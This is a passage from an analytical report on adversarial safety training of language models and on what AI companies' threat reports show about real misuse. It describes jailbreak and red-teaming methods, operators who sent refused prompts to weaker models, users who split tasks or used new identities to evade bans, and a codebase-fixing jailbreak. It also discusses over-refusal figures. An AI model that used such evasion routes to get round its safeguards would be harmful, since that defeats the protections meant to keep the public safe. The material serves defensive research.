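Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, go further and reject both the shared model and the zero-sum payoff. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters can also weaken the attacker, which may learn to refuse to write attacks.

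AdvGame avoids a zero-sum payoff because an attacker who wins whenever the defender does badly can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. It instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a benign one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The gibberish problem is separate from the one discussed earlier, where a zero-sum payoff treated the user's gain as the provider's loss.

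The judge in AdvGame picks the better of two outputs, because Paulus and colleagues expect such comparisons to be more reliable than scores for single answers. When the judge scored each answer separately instead, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%.

They also show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each side can choose any probabilities for its outputs. But the equilibrium includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and this penalty leaves some chance of unsafe answers. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to

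(its original probability) × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives an unsafe answer 30% of the time and a safe one 70%. With β = 0.1, the value used in AdvGame, and a reward difference of 1, the unsafe answer's probability falls to about 2 in 100,000. If the difference is only 0.2, it is still about 5.5%. Even perfect convergence therefore wouldn't make every answer safe when the rewards barely separate safe from unsafe ones.

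### Comparing the three methods

All three papers tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, but they used different judges. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Liu and colleagues (WildGuard as judge) | Wen and colleagues (Qwen3Guard) | Paulus and colleagues (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
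| MAGIC | | 19.8% | |
| AdvGame | | | 8.5% |

The figures for the same original model differ by almost 17 percentage points across columns. Differences in judges and test settings can therefore affect the figures as much as some reported improvements do, so only comparisons within a column are fair. MAGIC and AdvGame each did much better than Self-RedTeam, but which of the two is safer can't be determined from the table.

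MAGIC's lead may also be partly due to the judge, Qwen3Guard, which supplied MAGIC's training rewards too. With GPT-4o as judge, an automated rewriting attack succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests against MAGIC and 32% against Self-RedTeam, a smaller gap than in the table. That test used different prompts, so the change of judge may not fully explain the smaller gap.

AdvGame's protection depended on the kind of attack. An automated attack that writes readable prompts succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. An attack that adds unreadable strings of characters succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more than the 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited their training to readable attacks, so the second attack used prompts of a kind that the attacker in training never sent.

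The improvements also came with more over-refusal in some cases. AdvGame made both models answer fewer WildJailbreak prompts that look suspicious but are benign. The share answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama and from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen.

### Whether the attacker needs to adapt

Training the attacker takes extra computation, so a provider might prefer to train the defender against fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-14B. The model trained against fixed attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5% of disguised WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% for the model trained against an adapting attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also became repetitive, using one tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the attacker and defender trained together in self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

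Paulus and colleagues found a similar benefit on the 7B model, with harmful answers falling from 16.6% to 8.5% when the attacker could learn. In MAGIC, however, harmful answers were more common with a learning attacker (19.8%) than with a frozen one (12.7%). But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 94.5% for the defender trained against the learning attacker. Training against a learning attacker thus seems to improve the balance between safety and over-refusal, though it does not always reduce harmful answers.

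### Detectors that overfit to one opponent

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this kind of training on account monitoring. They simulated state-run influence accounts on Twitter, using records from 12 real campaigns and holding back eight for testing. A simulated account chooses the emotion, type and timing of its next post, and a language model writes the text. After each post, the detector waits, flags the account or lets it pass. The detector gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a missed account and a small amount each time it waits.

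The accounts aimed to avoid detection, attract engagement, or both. Some started as copies of real campaign behaviour, while others had already learned to attract engagement or evade a fixed detector. These combinations of goal and starting point, plus one non-adapting control, made ten games. In each adaptive game, old opponents sometimes returned so that neither side forgot how to deal with them.

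Tian and Rizoiu then tested every trained account policy against every detector, a procedure called cross-play. They used the results to train one more detector against all ten policies, adding them from easiest to hardest. The scores below reflect both missed accounts and false alarms. Perfect detection scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector's training | Accounts that began as copies | Accounts that began with engagement training | Accounts that began with evasion training |
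|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Games with copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Games with engagement-trained accounts | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Games with evasion-trained accounts | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All ten policies, easiest first | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Each of the three detectors trained on a single kind of account was better than the other two at detecting that kind. The detector trained on copies scored 0.75 against copies but did worse than guessing against evasion-trained accounts. A provider that tested this detector only against copies would badly overestimate its protection.

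The last row partly measures memory, because the detector had trained against those same policies. In a fairer test, the detector was frozen and new evading accounts were trained against it. It missed 18% to 23% of these accounts, compared with an average of 15% for the familiar policies. On real campaigns by state actors absent from its training, it scored 0.81, against 0.62 for a detector trained only on the archives. IOHunter, an existing method that uses connections between accounts and no simulated opponents, scored 0.79, so co-evolution had only a small advantage on real data.

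### From a training equilibrium to real users

The attackers in the three language-model papers differ from real users in their payoffs. In the earlier formula for a user's gain, G = p·k·v − s − q·L − o, they have no search cost s, no account to lose (so L = 0), and no outside option o. They also place the same value on every harmful request of a given kind, and they can't choose to stop. Training can lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it can't show whether users would be deterred or move to another provider.

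A simulated attacker rewarded only for getting through can lead a provider to choose the wrong safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model lets through 5% of attempts and another lets through 8%. Only the second has account review, which catches 10% of attempts. The help is worth 20 to the user, the effort of an attempt subtracts 0.2, and getting caught subtracts 20. The expected payoff of an attempt is 0.05 × 20 − 0.2 = 0.8 on the first model and 0.08 × 20 − 0.2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.6 on the second. The simulated attacker would do better against the second model, but real users would attack only the first.

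These methods also train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, whereas harmful ones may be rare in real use. On Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC cut harmful answers to disguised WildJailbreak prompts from 58.3% to 7.6%, while refusals of benign ones rose from 0% to 5.6%. If one request in a thousand were harmful and users' requests resembled the test prompts, MAGIC would produce about 51 fewer harmful answers and 5,600 more refusals of benign requests per 100,000 requests. Most real requests look far less suspicious than those in the test, so the true number of refusals should be much lower, but a provider can estimate it only from its own traffic.

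Both sides keep learning during training, but a released model stays fixed until its next update while users keep looking for ways around its safeguards. The provider has in effect moved first, as in a Stackelberg game. The test closest to these conditions is therefore to train a new attacker against the frozen model, as Tian and Rizoiu did with their detector, and to keep training the attacker until it stops improving.

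A modeller could add the missing payoffs to the game by reducing the attacker's reward for each attempt, closing its account after several refusals, and letting it leave for a less protected model. The values chosen would matter a great deal. In Tian and Rizoiu's simulations, the attacker's objective explained 69% of the variation in how much accounts improved at surviving detection. Accounts that sought only engagement became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional reposting that had exposed earlier campaigns. A defender trained against an attacker with the wrong goals may therefore practise on behaviour that real users have no reason to adopt.

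## Comparing the models with the record of real misuse

Researchers choose the goals of a simulated attacker. Evidence about real users comes mainly from AI companies' threat reports, which describe some of the accounts the companies have banned and, less often, what the people behind those accounts did after the ban.

### What three hypotheses predict

The models support three different expectations. If the contest is near a stable equilibrium, the number of attempts should stay fairly steady while payoffs stay the same, and should fall slightly if attempts become slightly harder or more expensive. In an arms race, each side responds to the other's spending by spending more, and neither side's spending levels off. Under displacement, misuse moves to weaker systems.

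| After one provider strengthens a safeguard | Stable equilibrium | Arms race | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at that provider | Settle at a new level | Fall, then recover as users invest more | Fall and stay low |
| Attempts elsewhere | Change little | Change little | Rise |
| Spending on both sides | Levels off | Keeps rising | Levels off at that provider |

Displacement can occur alongside either of the others. For example, after some users leave, the contest with those who stay may settle into an equilibrium.

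An arms race is also hard to recognize early. Suppose each side spends 10 units per quarter plus 0.8 for every unit the other spent in the previous quarter, and both start at 10. Each side's spending goes 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 and eventually levels off at 50. If each side adds 1.1 instead of 0.8, spending goes 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and never levels off. Spending rises throughout the first year in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the increases are shrinking (8, 6.4, 5.1) or growing (11, 12.1, 13.3).

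### Biology users who returned, moved or met no obstacle

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse, so the cases are better evidence of what determined users can do than of how often they do it.

Five cases concern biology. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, describes the people involved as working scientists, and doesn't claim they intended harm. The same research could help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed and called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

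In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to alter the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Anthropic linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The operator also changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude.

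This operator returned and used Claude to write much of the new software, but went elsewhere with the requests that Claude would refuse. A model in which each user either attempts misuse here or leaves would not capture this behaviour. The model needs to let users choose the outside option separately for each request.

A researcher working on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting the virus to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Displacement to a weaker model can therefore reduce harm even when it doesn't reduce activity. If a strong model's help would add 50 units of expected harm and a weak model's adds 10, the move prevents 40 units even though the number of messages stays the same.

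The other three biology cases provide less evidence of how users react to safeguards, because the safeguards barely hindered them. Someone used one account to draft an entire grant application with Opus 5 in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. Its operator used the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, which suggests that the operator had returned under a new identity. The other two users were researchers who worked on venoms and toxins with little interference from the biology classifier, which Anthropic had designed for known weapons, not new compounds. Anthropic banned both in May for using Claude from unsupported regions and doesn't report what they did afterwards.

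Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the total isn't a count of misuse, and one month of data can't show a trend.

### Companies and criminals that adapted

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from illicit distillation, the covert use of one company's model to train another's. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Fable but gave up after safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. In most other cases, observers have to guess why a user switched. However, Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and outsiders can't check the records behind its account.

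When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts held by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. As the model of repeated play predicts, a ban is a small setback for a user who has replacement identities ready. It is even smaller when the account belongs to someone else. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so blocking a key would also have interrupted a legitimate customer's service.

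Other users changed their methods. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign using the few that worked. After Anthropic began showing summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, labs found ways around the summaries, and Anthropic added a further restriction with Fable 5.1. These moves look like an arms race, but they could also be early steps toward an equilibrium. Telling the two apart would require figures for each side's spending over time.

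Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer adapted by splitting the work into smaller tasks. In a weapons case, a group in Yemen had already built simulation software that didn't rely on Claude, so a ban could stop only part of its work.

OpenAI has also seen users return. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, probably based in Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other video-generating models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

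Using several models isn't necessarily a sign of displacement. A fraudulent dating-app company used Claude for conversations, a smaller model for suggested replies and a third for images, because each did a different job. The order of events can also be unclear. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform. The people behind the operation may have moved to Claude after a ban or used both services from the start.

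In most of the other cases, Anthropic reports a ban but no later activity. The users may have stopped, moved to another provider or returned unnoticed. The cases therefore show that some determined users return, adapt and move, but not what share of banned users do.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

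On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but objected that weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration. It later reported that every model it tested could do so, including the small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that recalling models on that basis across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical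 facts.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. When this classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, were conditions for lifting the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, presents the new safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. It adds that some users soon complained about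 blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

The dispute also affected other companies. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might have to control which employees and automated tools could reach a restricted model, even indirectly. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

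A modeller can add the government as a third player that changes J, the legal and commercial consequences in the provider's payoff. Suppose stricter safeguards lower the provider's payoff by 5 by blocking legitimate requests and raise it by 2 by preventing harm that the provider counts as its own. The provider wouldn't adopt them for these effects alone. But if they also reduce the chance of a suspension from 10% to 2%, and a suspension would lower the payoff by 100, they raise the expected payoff by another 8 and become worthwhile.

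The provider's best response then depends on what alarms officials as well as what helps attackers. If officials may suspend a model over any jailbreak, the provider has a reason to spend heavily on fixing minor ones and to avoid outside tests that might find more. Anthropic's proposed severity scale could reduce this problem if governments used it, because providers could then predict which jailbreaks officials would act on.

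The suspension is poor evidence about displacement because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal level of attempts. Anthropic's September report also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models.

### Cheap attacks and early investment

The argument that providers are in an arms race they can't win starts from the premise that attackers need less effort than defenders. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past detection faster than defenders can update it. The group was evading defences on victims' computers, not the safeguards around Claude, but jailbreaks can create a similar imbalance.

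Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a jailbreak costs $300 and repairing it costs $10,000. Attackers with a combined budget of $30,000 a month find 100 jailbreaks, and the provider spends $1 million a month on repairs. If the provider instead spends $5 million up front on a classifier that raises the cost of finding each jailbreak to $15,000, the same attackers find only two a month. Repairs fall to $20,000 a month, so the classifier pays for itself in just over five months, and each month of delay adds almost $1 million in repairs.

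Red-team tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that the effort needed to attack some models has risen sharply. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Testers spent thousands of hours on those safeguards, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by June 30. This evidence weakens the claim that providers can't win but supports the claim that they need to invest early.

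A higher price per jailbreak doesn't show whether attackers are spending more in total. If the price rises 40-fold while the number of searches falls 50-fold, total spending falls by a fifth. Nobody seems to have published the number of searches.

The argument also assumes that attackers keep spending money on attacking the same provider. Zhipu and the biology platform sent some of their requests elsewhere. A well-protected provider can therefore stay ahead of attackers on its own system while misuse continues on others. An early investment by one company protects the public fully only if the alternatives are less useful or also become harder to misuse.

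### Why published cases can't settle the question

Companies can report only the misuse they detect. Suppose a provider faces 1,000 misuse attempts in one quarter and detects 20% of them, or 200. In the next quarter, attempts fall to 600, but a better detector finds 40% of them, or 240. Reported cases then rise by 20% even though attempts fell by 40%.

The measured return rate of banned users also depends on how many of them the provider recognizes. Suppose a provider bans 100 users and later recognizes 30 of them under new identities. If it recognizes half of those who return, about 60 have come back, compared with about 33 if it recognizes 90%. The provider is most likely to miss the users who changed their behaviour most, so the record probably understates adaptation.

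Detection can also come late. OpenAI's report of October 8, 2026 describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to prepare nearly 100 articles for real news outlets. The articles began appearing in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the ban. A chart of bans by date would put all of that activity in the wrong period.

Users are also hard to count, because an account isn't the same as a user. In Anthropic's cases, one reseller's account served more than a dozen customers, while one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Without knowing how many people were behind them or how many were banned each month, it's impossible to tell from the total whether attempts were steady. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*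 counts two "clusters" of accounts, and a cluster could be one person or a large organization.

Companies also choose what to publish. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, but a cumulative total can only rise, so it can't show whether misuse is falling. OpenAI didn't disclose the number of accounts in the October operations or identify the people ultimately responsible, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Google has published a tracker of distillation attacks, but the companies don't count cases the same way, so their figures can't be added together.

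Publication can serve a company's interests too. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for trusted-access programmes and data retention, both of which it already favoured. The cases may still be accurate, but a company has less reason to feature cases in which its preferred safeguards failed or did nothing.

Even detailed internal records can mislead. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian campaign that set up a fake research organization in Latin America. The campaign's operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could claim credit for, whether or not they had been involved. An investigator who accepted the operators' reports would overestimate what the misuse achieved, and therefore the payoff from attempting it.

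Models and safeguards also changed during the period. The influenza researcher switched from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, not because a new safeguard appeared. When a more capable model and a stronger classifier are released together, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

No published study seems to have fitted an equilibrium model to records from a deployed AI system. The closest work uses security games with human players or simulated accounts based on past campaigns. Claims that the real contest is in equilibrium, or that it is a permanent arms race, therefore rest on theory.

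### Data that would allow a test

Providers could make such a study possible by publishing a few series of figures, with a delay and in broad categories so that the figures don't help attackers:

- Weekly attempts and successes in each domain, with an estimate of how many the provider missed. It could estimate this by planting test accounts. If it detects 40 of 100 planted accounts and 200 real ones, the true number of real ones is about 500, or more if real users hide better than testers.
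- The share of banned users that the provider sees again within 30 and 90 days, how they returned, and how confident it is in linking the old and new identities.
- The dates of model releases, safeguard changes and repairs, including when each exploit was first used as well as when someone reported it.
- Review rates, penalties and mistaken bans. With these, a researcher could test the review game's prediction that a heavier penalty reduces attempts only until the provider cuts its reviews.
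- The number of users banned by one provider who appear at another soon afterwards. Providers would need a way to match identities without revealing them to each other, and records from before the ban to distinguish moving from using both services all along.
- Spending on safeguards by quarter, and the market prices of jailbreaks and replacement accounts. These would help distinguish an arms race from an approach to equilibrium.

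Figures collected during normal operation would still leave the cause of a change uncertain, because providers strengthen safeguards when they expect more misuse. An experiment would be more informative. Suppose a provider randomly divides flagged accounts into two groups, tells one that it will review 10% of accounts and the other that it will review 30%, and keeps to those rates. If 2% of accounts in the first group and 1% in the second attempt misuse, the provider would need about 2,300 accounts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. More groups with rates in between would show whether attempts fall gradually or drop suddenly at one rate.

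The provider should limit this experiment to less serious misuse, since lighter review could expose other people to harm. It should also put all accounts that seem to belong to one person in the same group. Otherwise users could move their attempts to whichever of their accounts are reviewed less, and the provider would mistake that shift for deterrence.
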